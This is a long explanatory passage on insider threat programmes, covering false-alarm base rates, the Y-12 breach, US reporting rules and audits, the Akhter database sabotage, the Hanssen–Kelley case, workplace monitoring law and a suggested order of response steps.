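The formula treats each decision separately, but the same few people have to handle all the alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 1 record in 50,000 related to an intrusion.

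Even if the detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged just 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it caught only 70 percent of intrusions, the share of true alarms would fall only from about 66 to 58 percent. The false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate because there are so many harmless records. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 percent of alarms would be true, and Axelsson thought that nobody would care when one went off. He admitted that his starting probabilities were subjective, and he didn't test how people respond to alarms. The same arithmetic applies to monitors for AI agents, with different base rates.

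Two percent is also the figure for night copying at the payroll company, where it was enough to justify talking to everyone. But the workload there is manageable, at 204 conversations over a year, while checking 100 alarms every day may not be. If tired analysts properly examine only half of the alarms, the benefit of the alarm falls by half, and the threshold should rise. A false alarm therefore also does harm by making analysts less likely to examine the next alarm.

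The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site is an example. *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, describes how guards responded. One silenced an alarm without looking out of the nearby gun port or viewing glass. Another pointed a movable camera at the right area but didn't notice the protesters in the picture. A fixed camera covering that area had been out of service for about six months. When the protesters hammered on the wall of the uranium store, officers assumed they were maintenance workers, who the officers said often turned up at night without warning.

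A senior security official told the inquiry that false alarms and relying too much on guards to make up for broken equipment may have made the force complacent. Oak Ridge Today reported that members of Congress later heard that animals had set off many of the alarms, which might have "numbed" the guards. Both opinions were formed after the event, but operators also told auditors that constant false alarms distracted them.

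It's unclear how many more false alarms the new system produced. Bunn and Sagan give a figure of ten times as many, but the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) puts the increase at nearly 25 percent when the system was introduced. Over the 27 months from May 2012, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35 percent of those that operators handled. The two sources may have counted different things. If the smaller figure is right, either guards tire of false alarms more easily than the tenfold figure suggests, or the broken camera and poor communication contributed more to the failure.

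The guards mistakenly applied a high threshold to looking through a window, which takes a few seconds. They were probably right that any given alarm was false, and the hammering had a believable explanation. But the building held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. With C so small and B so large, even a tiny probability of an intruder justified a look.

### Thresholds that drift

An organisation may set a sensible threshold and then gradually abandon it. *Modeling the Emergence of Insider Threat Vulnerabilities* (Martinez-Moyano, Rich and colleagues, 2006) describes a computer simulation of how this happens, which uses data from more than 200 cases and concentrates on long-running fraud. Defenders in the model combine several signs into a score and act if it is above their threshold. They then adjust the threshold according to the results they remember.

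The simulated insider begins by testing the defences with small violations. When nobody notices these, the defenders come to think the risk is low and grow complacent, while the insider becomes more confident. Once he thinks he is likely enough to succeed, he attacks. The defenders lower their threshold and act on weaker signs only after the attack.

Martinez-Moyano and colleagues chose the model's settings to reproduce this pattern, so the simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but not that real organisations behave this way. The payroll company's figures give a separate reason to expect drift. After 204 conversations, its managers would know that about 200 had been pointless. If a conversation stops one harmful insider in five, they would have prevented slightly less than one attack on average, and the person they stopped would be unlikely to mention it. Somebody they had already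 spoken to might also attack. The policy would look like a failure even if it was producing the 600 units of benefit in the calculation.

Managers who learn only from visible results tend to raise the threshold in quiet years and lower it too far after an attack. To resist this, they can write down before the policy begins how many false alarms they expect. If they expect about 200, then 200 harmless conversations would be no reason to abandon the policy, but 2,000 would show that someone had badly misjudged how common the sign was.

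### Whether anyone can estimate the numbers

The strongest practical objection to calculating a threshold is that nobody knows the inputs. Andersen, Cappelli and colleagues (2004), in *Preliminary System Dynamics Maps of the Insider Cyber-threat Problem*, say data on computer attacks are poor because attackers hide what they do, defenders collect only what they need for the task at hand, and organisations rarely share what they have. They add that people's judgements of rare events can be badly distorted. A company with 10,000 staff might go years without a serious insider attack, so it can't tell from its own experience whether the base rate is 1 in 10,000 or 5 in 10,000. In the earlier table, that difference determines whether night copying justifies any response.

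Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of acting wrongly and the harm of failing to act, even if nobody has estimated either. A manager who won't raise a concern with an employee until he is 50 percent sure is acting as though a needless conversation were as bad as losing the chance to prevent a theft. Few managers would defend that if asked. One who suspends people only when he is 90 percent sure is treating a wrongful suspension as nine times as bad as failing to make a justified one. That is easier to defend, particularly if suspension would end a career and seldom prevents the harm.

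Managers can't avoid making this judgement, but that doesn't make their estimates any better. A figure such as 5.9 percent in someone's file looks like a measurement, even if it came from multiplying three guesses. The calculation is safer as a check on a general policy than as a score for an individual. It can show that a conversation makes sense across a wide range of guesses, or that the case for suspension fails if one likelihood ratio is slightly wrong.

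The calculation also faces a moral objection that better data would not resolve. The organisation receives most of B, while the harmless employee bears most of C. If the security office sets both figures, it can make almost any suspension look worthwhile by understating the harm to the person suspended. Staff who might be wrongly suspended therefore have a good claim to a say in setting C.

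## Reporting and action rules in existing programmes

Existing programmes set their thresholds in words instead of percentages. In the United States, a supervisor must remove someone from nuclear weapons work on a "reasonable belief" that the person is not reliable, but the rule does not specify whether that means a 5 percent chance or a 50 percent chance. Where the wording is vague, colleagues and supervisors each have to set their own threshold.

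### What cleared staff must report about each other

Americans with access to classified information, apart from a few groups such as members of Congress, come under ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), a rule from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They must report eight kinds of behaviour in one another if it may be "of potential security or counterintelligence (CI) concern". These are:

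- refusing to follow rules or cooperate with security
- unexplained wealth or heavy debt
- alcohol abuse
- illegal drug use
- mental health problems that might affect how someone protects secrets
- crime
- misuse of government property or computers
- anything else that raises doubt about whether the colleague should keep a clearance.

ClearanceJobs (2021), a news site for clearance holders, called this duty the "nark rule".

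ODNI is much more exact about what people must report about themselves than about what they must report about colleagues. Someone with a Top Secret clearance must report a debt more than 120 days overdue, a windfall of $10,000 or more, and a foreign flatmate who stays longer than 30 days. The wording for a colleague's money troubles is "excessive indebtedness", which coworkers cannot measure. The appendix on the details that reports must contain has headings for marriages, bank accounts and foreign passports, but none for refusing to follow rules or misusing a computer.

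Staff in PERSEREC's focus groups had asked which reports were compulsory. Under Directive 3, all eight kinds are compulsory, including reports of the drinking and emotional problems that those staff were least willing to report. Anyone who fails to report can lose their own clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks whether contractors comply. The penalty gives people a reason to report, but it does not help them decide whether a colleague who drinks at lunch has an alcohol problem. ODNI took on monitoring how well the requirements work, but the directive does not require anyone to publish the number of reports or their outcomes.

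Continuous vetting also gives officials information that doesn't depend on colleagues. Computers keep checking clearance holders against criminal, financial and other records. This is replacing background checks that investigators repeated every few years. With a check every ten years, an arrest at a random time would go unnoticed for five years on average unless somebody reported it, while an automated check can find it within days.

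That gain is limited to events that leave a record. No database would have shown Hasan's lecture or Teixeira apparently slipping notes into his pocket, so vetting can't replace reports from coworkers. It is also much easier to show that vetting finds debts and arrests sooner than that it prevents attacks. A count of alerts would not be enough to show prevention, because most people with a debt or an arrest were never going to harm anyone.

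### The Defense Department's thirteen thresholds

In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a Secret clearance, killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. The Defense Department then set up the DoD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC) to combine its branches' information about insiders. Staff report a concern to a supervisor or security office, which passes it to their branch's insider threat office, called a hub. The hub must refer any case that meets at least one of 13 thresholds to DITMAC. According to DCSA's *DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC)*, DITMAC then analyses the case and recommends a response, the hub carries out the response, and DITMAC follows the case to the end.

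The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) reprints the thresholds as they stood in December 2016. Some leave little to judgement. A hub must refer anyone arrested for violence or in contact with "known or suspected" terrorists. If the rule on contact with terrorists had existed in 2009 and the FBI had shared Hasan's first message to Aulaqi, a hub would have had to refer Hasan without deciding whether he was doing research.

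A deliberate breach of computer rules counts the first time, but for careless breaches the hub must wait for a pattern, meaning "two or more incidents closely related in time". At the payroll company, this wording would leave out the administrator's quarrel and his access request. His night-time copying would count on the first night if it was deliberate misuse and on the second if it was only careless, so the hub would still have to guess what he intended.

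The threshold for behaviour is looser and covers people who seem "emotionally unstable, irresponsible, dysfunctional, violent, paranoid, bizarre, anti-social, or aggressive". *The MIROR Journal* (2023), which West Point publishes, reports that the department's insider threat programmes support nearly 15 million personnel. If one in a hundred of them seemed irresponsible to somebody in a given year, the hubs would have about 150,000 people to refer. The thresholds do contain some protections, since neither seeking counselling nor criticising the government is in itself a reason for referral.

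### What the auditors found

The auditors looked at 215 incidents from five hubs and judged that 200 met a threshold. By March 2021, the hubs had referred 115 of those 200 incidents but not the other 85.

| Hub | Incidents that met a threshold | Not referred | Referred, with a known delay | Delay of more than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 54 | 9 | 45 | 33 |
| Navy | 67 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
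| Marine Corps | 30 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Defense Logistics Agency | 25 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Defense Health Agency | 24 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 85 | 102 | 51 |

Half of the referrals with a known delay took more than 180 days, and eight took more than two years. The department had set no deadline. For another 13 referrals, the hubs had not recorded when they received the incident.

These figures don't show how often hubs miss cases in general, because the auditors did not choose incidents at random. They picked 143 that the hubs had recorded as referred and 72 that the hubs had marked as serious enough to refer but had not referred. Since 85 were missing, at least 13 of them must have been incidents that the hubs had recorded as referred.

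Several hubs had not referred incidents to DITMAC because they thought the danger had passed or the case belonged to someone else. The Navy hub did not refer a person arrested for assault and unlawful videotaping, because the charges were later dropped and no further trouble followed. The Defense Health Agency's hub did not refer someone who had resigned. It sent another case, about messages suggesting the writer wanted to hurt themselves and others, to the writer's command instead of to DITMAC. The Army hub said a domestic violence case was not high risk, although the case was labelled high risk in the hub's own tracker.

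The hubs decided whether to pass on information using something like the threshold for taking action. Dropped charges are a fair reason not to suspend someone but a poor reason not to refer the case, because the Navy hub could not know what another part of the department had on file about the same person. Resignation is also a poor reason not to refer a case, since the person may come back as a contractor.

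The case that most closely matched the standard warning signs was at the Defense Logistics Agency. An employee there had changed sharply in personality and performance, been hostile to colleagues, and written to senior managers idealising Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency documents in 2013. The hub referred the case only in June 2022, after the auditors had reviewed it.

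The auditors tested whether hubs followed the rules. Their report does not show whether any of the 85 people went on to do harm, how many of the 115 referrals were false alarms, or what DITMAC achieved with them. A hub that rightly ignored a badly drawn threshold would still fail this audit. The National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, both disagreed when the auditors told them to review their old incidents. The public version of the audit redacts their reasons.

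Supervision of the hubs was also weak. In 2017 the department created an office to check their compliance, but by February 2022 the office had not begun any assessments. Officials cancelled the programme's 2020 annual report to the Secretary of Defense because of "processing delays". They promised the auditors that a revised directive, planned for mid-2023, would set deadlines.

### Immediate removal from nuclear work

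The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* covers people who work with nuclear weapons or have access to the nuclear material most useful for making them. Every year they go through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment that includes an interview with a psychologist, random drug and alcohol tests, and a check of their security file. They must report anything about a colleague that "could indicate a reliability concern", and can report it to a supervisor, programme manager, doctor or psychologist. This choice should help people who would speak only to somebody they trust.

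A supervisor who reasonably believes that a worker is not reliable must take the worker off these duties at once. The supervisor must also bar the worker from the areas that hold the material, even with an escort, and tell a programme manager within 24 hours. The worker receives written notice within five business days of the manager's order. The removal is "an interim, precautionary action" and is not in itself a reason to stop the worker's pay. The manager then either returns the worker to these duties, with written reasons, or begins a process that can end with the worker losing certification. The worker can contest that loss before an administrative judge.

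Protecting a suspended worker's pay reduces the harm if the worker turns out to be no threat, which justifies a lower action threshold. With the invented figures for the payroll company, cutting the harm of a wrongful suspension from 20 units to 5 would lower the threshold from 4.8 percent to about 1.2 percent.

The protection is incomplete, however, because the programme sets no deadline for the manager's evaluation. A precaution can last for months while colleagues draw their own conclusions. At a hearing, the worker must show that the decision was "clearly erroneous" or that there are extraordinary circumstances. The judge must settle any doubt against the worker and disregard evidence that the worker has reformed since the decision. These strict rules are defensible for people who handle nuclear explosives, but they would be hard to justify at a payroll company.

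One supervisor can remove a worker, but two officials must agree to order a drug or alcohol test because of suspicious behaviour. This makes sense if a removal is easy to reverse and a failed test is not, but less sense if removed workers wait a long time to return.

When the Department of Energy revised its Human Reliability Program, a member of the public objected that the standard for temporary removal was too subjective and asked for specific criteria. In *Human Reliability Program* (2018), the department replied by tying every removal to its list of worrying behaviours and conditions. But that list includes moodiness and "the appearance of being under unusual stress", and it ends with any unusual conduct that tends to show that someone is unreliable. A supervisor who wanted to remove a difficult subordinate could therefore usually find a suitable entry.

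Workers must also tell the programme's medical staff at once about any condition that needs medication or treatment. This rule would help close the gap in Ivins's case, but it could discourage a depressed worker from seeking treatment.

The programme's rules do not require the Department of Energy to publish how many people supervisors remove, how many go back to work, or how long they wait. Those figures would show how often the programme acts on a false alarm. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), due to take effect in July 2026 unless it drew significant objections, would make the programme's rules expire after five years if the department did not renew them. The department would have to invite comments on costs and benefits before letting the rules lapse, and that may be an occasion to ask for the figures.

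### British advice to trust your instincts

NPSA, the British authority, gives advice instead of setting legal duties, and sets a very low threshold for reporting. In a video for a campaign called It's OK to Say, NPSA tells employees, "Trust your instincts". They can tell a manager or a security guard, use a hotline or, "if safe and appropriate", speak to the person concerned. Managers can pass a concern to the welfare department as well as to security, personnel or vetting staff.

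The campaign responds to employees seeing unusual behaviour and neither reporting it nor stepping in, a problem that NPSA's research has "frequently highlighted", according to its *Monitoring and Assessment*. NPSA's *One Bad Apple?* (2015) gives line managers the job of supporting vulnerable or disaffected staff because managers are often the first to notice a change. Like the critical pathway, NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* treats an employer's failure to act as part of the problem.

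This approach suits an organisation whose first step is a friendly conversation. But an employee's instincts may reflect prejudice, such as unease about devout Muslim colleagues. Advice is also harder to audit than a duty, because nobody can count the instincts that people ignored.

### Three ways to design a rule

PERSEREC's short list from 2005 is the clearest example of **a list of behaviours that staff must always report**. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* recommends it on the grounds that judgement calls often lead to indecision or silence. The listed behaviours are serious and need "little or no speculation", so a witness only has to decide whether one of them happened. The co-worker who saw Jonathan Pollard carry Top Secret papers out of the building could have followed such a rule without knowing anything about espionage.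 A list also makes it easier to report a senior colleague, because the reporter is following an instruction rather than making an accusation.

Behaviour that witnesses can report without speculating tends to come late, though, and may already be part of the crime. Insiders can also read the list and avoid what is on it. Officials guard against these gaps by adding broader entries, which is how Directive 3, the DITMAC thresholds and the Human Reliability Program all came to include wording that could cover almost any odd behaviour. With wording that broad, witnesses again have to judge for themselves what to report.

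In **a judgement of the whole person**, someone weighs all the evidence together, as the nuclear programme's managers do with the supervisor's and doctor's findings and the test results. This avoids treating each fact separately. A manager who asks about the server move may clear the payroll administrator in five minutes. But favouritism or dislike can affect the judgement, and it can be no more reliable than the file. The FBI's investigator in Washington weighed Hasan's record as a whole, and the praise in it misled him.

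**A computed risk score** can combine more records than any person could read. The Army's hub uses machine learning to find patterns of behaviour that may indicate a risk, and its analysts then consult experts and assess the person, according to an Army notice in *The MIROR Journal*. In the same issue, Savannah Grace Clemente and Nik Seetharaman of Anduril, a weapons company, argue that analysts can learn little from an alert about printing or copying without context, such as whether the employee has been emailing a foreign recruiter. The San Diego office relied on memory to connect Hasan's later messages to his first, and software that linked them would have made up for this.

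A score applies the same formula to everyone, but it can count one innocent cause several times and it leaves out anything that wasn't recorded. Analysts may also defer to a high score without asking what produced it. A score also doesn't make people act on it faster. In the audit, the Army hub took more than 180 days on each of 33 of its 45 referrals, although those cases predate the 2023 notice and may not reflect the hub's current tools.

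The designs work better when each is used at a different step than as alternatives. A short list suits compulsory reports, provided that staff can also report vague worries voluntarily, with no penalty if they don't. Analysts can use a score to match names and to decide which reports to read first. Any step that would hurt a harmless person needs human judgement. This division is based on the known failures of each design, not on a trial that compared them.

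### Who decides

The usual advice is to give that judgement to a team. Gardner and colleagues would involve managers, personnel staff, lawyers, physical security, computer staff and the people responsible for the data. Behavioural specialists also belong on the team, as in the nuclear programme. Each member can add something different in the payroll administrator's case. The personnel officer knows that he was passed over for promotion, and the IT director knows whether the server move is real. A psychologist can advise on how to approach an angry man without making things worse, and the lawyer knows which records the company may look at.

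Team members can also each assume that someone else is dealing with the matter, as the two task forces did with Hasan. The *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) from NITTF, the American task force that sets standards for federal programmes, starts with the appointment of a senior official. Each case also needs a named owner with the authority to decide when the team disagrees, and a deadline that fits the step. Switching off the administrator's bulk downloads can't wait for next month's meeting, but a decision to dismiss him should allow time to hear his side.

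The owner should record decisions not to act as carefully as decisions to act. For the administrator, the note might say that the IT director confirmed the server move, who asked him, and that a third night of copying after the move would reopen the case. The nuclear programme requires a similar record when a manager sends a worker back. The Navy hub's reason for not referring the videotaping case was wrong under the rules, but the auditors could challenge it because the hub was able to give a reason.

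Such notes could also provide the comparison group of harmless cases that collections of attacks lack. If the payroll company kept notes on all 204 employees who copied files at night, it could check after five years how many had proved harmful and correct its guess about how often the sign indicates harm. It would also be holding records of suspicions about some 200 innocent people, so it should remove their names as soon as it no longer needs them.

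## What happens after an organisation acts

An organisation's response can make an attack more likely even if it meets every deadline in the organisation's rules. In Keeney and colleagues' study of 49 saboteurs, most employers who had noticed worrying behaviour had imposed some consequence before the attack. The outcome can depend on which step managers take first and how they treat the person while taking it.

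### Responses that made matters worse

Shaw and Sellers' critical pathway model includes the employer's response as a cause of attacks. They warn that a sudden dismissal can backfire, and so can an interview if the interviewer is too aggressive or does not understand the employee's psychology.

One company fired its chief information officer for using his position to monitor the communications of key executives. Several years later he launched hacking attacks against the company. After he was caught, he said that security staff had dealt with him abruptly, rudely and angrily, and that this humiliation had motivated him. He had an interest in blaming the company, so his explanation is weak evidence of what caused the attacks. But the company would have lost nothing by firing him politely, so it didn't need strong evidence to do so.

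Shaw and Sellers also say that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 percent of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. The figure apparently comes from an unpublished manuscript, and it is hard to reconcile with Keeney and colleagues' finding that 59 percent of saboteurs had left their employer for any reason, including resignation. Neither figure shows that dismissal causes sabotage. Nearly everyone who loses a job does not attack their former employer, and employers tend to dismiss people who behave badly, some of whom might have attacked anyway.

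Shaw (2024) warns that managers may also mistake an employee's harmless outside contacts for a threat and, by overreacting, increase the risk. He is particularly concerned about staff whose values clash with their employer's, such as those who resented health rules at work during the pandemic. He offers this as a useful hypothesis based partly on practitioners' experience, and gives no figures.

### The Akhter brothers

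Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into a government computer. They later worked for a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. TechSpot identifies the contractor as Opexus. According to The Washington Times (2025), the convictions resurfaced when one of those agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, ran a background check on Sohaib. The company then decided to fire both brothers. Because the company acted on a criminal record rather than a behavioural warning sign, the case does not show when to suspect an employee, but it is evidence about how to remove an employee's access.

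The times below come from the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), and all are approximate.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | Sohaib looks up the password of a person who had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and gives it to Muneeb |
| 18 February, 4:50 p.m. | The company fires both brothers in an online meeting and disables Sohaib's account and remote connection |
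| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to get into the network and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb blocks other users from a government database and deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
| 5:52 p.m. | He has now deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 EEOC files from his company laptop to a USB drive |
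| 21 February | An accomplice wipes both brothers' company laptops |

The courts have since confirmed the main allegations in the indictment. *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, a Justice Department press release of May 2026, reports that a jury found Sohaib guilty of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegally possessing a firearm. The department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* says that Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026. According to a security company's report described in *Virginia twins arrested for conspiring to destroy government databases* (2025), Muneeb deleted 33 of the databases while he was still in the meeting with human resources.

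Few real cases come this close to a controlled comparison. A company fired two brothers with similar records in the same meeting, and both tried to get back into its network within five minutes. It had closed one brother's account, which kept him out, but had left the other's open, and he destroyed about 96 databases in an hour.

Closing Muneeb's account would not have been enough, because the 1,805 files were already on his laptop. The company also needed to lock the laptop remotely or get it back before he could copy or wipe anything. Keeping the brothers on would have been no safer, since they were already stealing a password more than two weeks before the meeting. The company was right to dismiss them, but it should have finished locking them out before telling them.

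### Evidence that support works

A supportive response might prevent an attack that a harsh one could provoke, but the evidence for this is thin. Gardner and colleagues recommend that employers use positive incentives, reduce stress at work and deal with workplace problems early. They cite a 2016 CERT study of whether insider incidents are less frequent where staff feel supported, engaged in their jobs and connected to colleagues. The study found a negative correlation between perceived support and insider misbehaviour.

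That is better evidence than a survey of attitudes alone, because the researchers also looked at misbehaviour. But the correlation may not mean that support prevents misbehaviour. Frequent incidents may make a workplace suspicious and unpleasant, and good managers may both support their staff and keep tighter control of their systems. "Misbehaviour" also covers much more than the rare, serious attacks that organisations fear most. No trial appears to have shown that introducing a support scheme reduces attacks.

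There is even less direct evidence that fair grievance procedures reduce attacks. The case of the humiliated chief information officer suggests that people remember how an employer treated them, and properly answering a complaint may give someone an alternative to revenge. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared attack rates before and after an employer improved its procedure. Employers can still justify fair procedures, and help for staff in debt or grief, because these measures, unlike suspension, also benefit the many staff who were never going to attack.

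Shaw says that therapy often reduces risk but that he and his colleagues have found many cases in which it did not prevent a hostile act. He advises security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a risk. So an employer who refers the payroll administrator to a counsellor should still refuse his request for the customers' bank details.

Documented cases of harm averted early are hard to find. Shaw and Sellers write that a successful intervention can take someone off the path to a hostile act, but they describe no such case. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, is a partial example, but the person who intervened was his wife.

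Hanssen began selling secrets to Soviet military intelligence in November 1979. In the spring of 1981 his wife found him in their basement reading a message from his handlers. He played down what he had done, and says that he confessed to a priest, who suggested giving the money to charity. He then broke off contact with the Soviets and stayed inactive for more than four years, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). In October 1985 he offered his services to the KGB. The information he sold over the next six years contributed to the execution of at least three people.

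Being found out by someone close to him apparently stopped Hanssen for a time, but he kept his access to Soviet files and nobody monitored how he used it. A conversation that leaves someone's access unchanged works only if he keeps his word. Hanssen stopped again in December 1991 and attributed this to guilt. The Inspector General was sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a new search for a spy.

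### Hanssen and Kelley

The FBI spent much of the 1990s looking for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, and came to believe it was Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General examined how this happened, using more than 368,000 pages of records and over 200 interviews, including long sessions with Hanssen. It found the FBI's initial choice of Kelley understandable given what investigators knew, but faulted the team for continuing to pursue him after an extensive investigation produced no conclusive evidence against him.

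Investigators found some of Kelley's behaviour suspicious and took it as support for their theory. They also believed that an objective, scientific process had produced his name. Senior managers had serious doubts but deferred to the team. The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented Kelley as a spy and did not reflect those doubts, and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. The FBI also left out important information about the weaknesses in its case, so the department could not judge it properly.

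The FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own staff during this search, although it had information suggesting that the spy might be one of them. Once the team had settled on Kelley, it had an explanation for the lost secrets and little reason to look for another. Any organisation can make the same mistake. If the payroll company decides that the administrator leaked its customer data, it may stop checking everyone else who could have copied it.

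The mistaken inquiry also helped prompt Hanssen to contact the Russians again. In the spring of 1999, he came across the investigation while searching the FBI's case files, and within a day he had learned the suspect's name. He decided to warn the Russians and, as he put it, "save" the CIA officer. He resumed contact that July, after more than seven years in which he had approached them only once, without success. The Inspector General gives two reasons for his return, his discovery of the investigation and his debt.

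People around Hanssen repeatedly noticed warning signs. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed the concern, partly because no procedure required him to pass it on. A few years later Hanssen broke into his colleagues' computers, then reported it himself as a demonstration of poor security, and nobody questioned him. When technicians caught him trying to install password-breaking software, he said he needed it to connect a colour printer. None of these security breaches appeared in his personnel or security file.

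The Inspector General already knew what Hanssen had done when writing about the case, and Hanssen in some ways did not fit the usual picture of a spy. He had six children, went to mass every day, and had no problem with drink, drugs or gambling. But his security breaches were serious when he committed them. The Inspector General concluded that they showed he was unfit to have access to sensitive information, though not necessarily that he was a spy. The FBI could have removed his access without accusing him of espionage.

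In 1995 FBI managers moved Robert Hanssen, a supervisor who was unable to manage staff, to a quiet liaison post at the State Department. He had a few hours of work a day and a computer connected to the FBI's case files. For six years nobody supervised him or wrote him a performance evaluation.

### The cost of a wrong suspicion

Kelley was nearly charged as the most damaging spy since Aldrich Ames. He avoided charges because the FBI identified Hanssen while prosecutors were still reviewing the case. The Inspector General's published summary does not name Kelley or describe what the investigation did to his career and family. This omission is typical of the available evidence, which covers employers' losses from harmful insiders in detail but includes little about how inquiries harm innocent people.

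Wrongly suspected people have something to lose even though most will never face a spy hunt. A systems administrator who loses access to the systems has no work to do, and his colleagues will notice. He may miss a promotion while the inquiry is open. If he leaves, a new employer may hear that there was "some problem". Even if he gets an apology, he won't know which colleague reported him, and he may start to distrust all of them. Investigating a contented employee can therefore make him resentful.

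These costs fall unevenly, because several recognised warning signs overlap with illness, lawful complaint and protected characteristics:

- **Illness.** Shaw and Sellers give anxiety, depression and alcoholism as examples of medical predispositions. Shaw also suggests that suicidal thoughts may be a gateway to insider acts, though he calls this a hypothesis and is still collecting data. Like the nuclear programme's medical rules, this could discourage people from seeking help.
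- **Identity.** In their summary of Chelsea Manning's case, Shaw and Sellers include "gender identity disorder" among her predispositions. An employer that used this as a warning sign would be marking out transgender staff for suspicion.
- **Complaints.** Shaw and Sellers list complaints of discrimination and racism among the stresses on Aaron Alexis, the Navy Yard gunman. Shaw describes software that searches staff messages for unusual levels of anger, blame and victimhood. An employee who writes several times to say that her manager is falsifying safety records would probably score highly on all of them.

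Whistleblowing is the hardest case because someone collecting documents to prove wrongdoing can leave the same traces in the logs as a thief. Before limiting anyone's access, an organisation should check whether the person has an open complaint and keep anyone named in it out of the decision. These steps would not give whistleblowers complete immunity. An employee who wants to expose falsified accounts seldom needs to copy every customer's bank details, and the company can ask about the copying without asking why he complained.

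### Limits on monitoring

The law also restricts what an employer may look at. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 sources for *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* and found that 28 US states have workplace privacy laws, which vary from state to state. New York requires employers to give staff written notice of electronic monitoring. A Maine law enacted in 2026 also makes employers state the type and purpose of monitoring, tell job applicants about it, and limit recording in employees' homes. Illinois employers may monitor their own equipment but may not demand access to personal accounts.

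Employers that break these limits may be liable for the breach and unable to use the evidence. Gelman and colleagues describe a New York case between two fitness companies, one of which had read an employee's personal email without authorisation. The court found that this broke a federal law on stored communications and barred the company from using the emails in the case.

In Europe, data protection law applies to records about staff even if managers collected the information in ordinary conversation. Managers at the clothing chain H&M kept notes on the health, time off and family problems of employees in Nuremberg, and used these notes when making decisions. They gathered some of the information by talking to the employees. The practice came to light after the files accidentally became visible on a shared network drive. A German data protection authority fined the company €35.3 million.

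The H&M case should worry anyone who designs a supportive response. British advice makes line managers responsible for noticing when someone is struggling and asking about it. A manager who writes down what he hears about a divorce or an illness, and stores it where others can use it in employment decisions, is doing something close to what H&M did. He can record that he offered help and when he will next check in, and leave out the diagnosis.

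Gelman and colleagues propose that monitoring tools should use only work-related behaviour and exclude personality traits, protected status and personal activities. This conflicts with the critical pathway, which starts from personality and psychiatric history. They do not quite settle the conflict, because they also want the tools to include "psychological" indicators, and they have not tested whether a narrower system would catch fewer harmful insiders. A narrower system would probably catch almost as many. Difficult personalities and unhappy home lives are weak signs because many harmless people have them. Copying files that a job does not require is rarer and closer to the harm.

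Gelman and colleagues also argue that collecting less data would leave analysts with fewer pointless alerts, and that telling staff about monitoring could make careless employees more careful. A determined thief might respond by switching to a USB drive or another channel that the employer isn't watching. They acknowledge that these effects still need empirical research.

### A practical order of steps

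No study has compared different sequences of response steps, but the cases suggest a sensible default sequence for a serious warning sign. An organisation can shorten it for a minor one.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** The payroll company should copy its existing logs to somewhere the administrator cannot reach. Muneeb Akhter was looking for ways to erase logs within ten minutes of losing his job. Copying records that the company already holds lawfully does little to a harmless employee, so this step can have a very low action threshold. Starting new surveillance is a more serious step and needs its own legal check.
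2. **Limit access reversibly.** The company can switch off bulk downloads and withhold the customer database while leaving the administrator able to do most of his job. It should list every account and device beforehand and change them together, because one forgotten account can defeat the whole step.
3. **Speak to the person.** This should follow within the hour, since a failed login will tell him that something has happened. The manager can say what the company saw, explain that the restriction is temporary and ask what he was doing. A courteous question about the server move may end the matter.
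4. **Investigate.** Investigators should write down at the start what would clear him, and list everyone else who had the same access. Someone outside the team should read the file and argue for his innocence, and whoever makes the decision should see the gaps in the evidence as well as its strengths. The team pursuing Kelley lacked an effective check of this kind.
5. **Decide.** The decision-maker should separate what the person has done from what he might do. A proven breach can justify discipline or permanently reduced access even when the evidence of a planned attack is weak.
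6. **Restore or remove.** If the company dismisses him, it should close all his accounts and secure his laptop before the meeting begins, and then treat him with respect during it. If it clears him, it should return his access promptly.

For most early signs, the organisation should talk to the person first. After the administrator's quarrel with his manager, there is no evidence to protect and no reason to restrict anything, and a friendly talk may be all he needs. Securing his laptop before that talk would be odd and rather insulting.

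Speaking to the person first is dangerous when he could do serious damage within minutes, when the main evidence is on a device he controls, or when he may have an accomplice he could warn. A suspected spy usually meets the last two conditions, so the organisation should call in investigators before it says or changes anything he might notice. The investigators may prefer to leave some of his access open and watch what he does.

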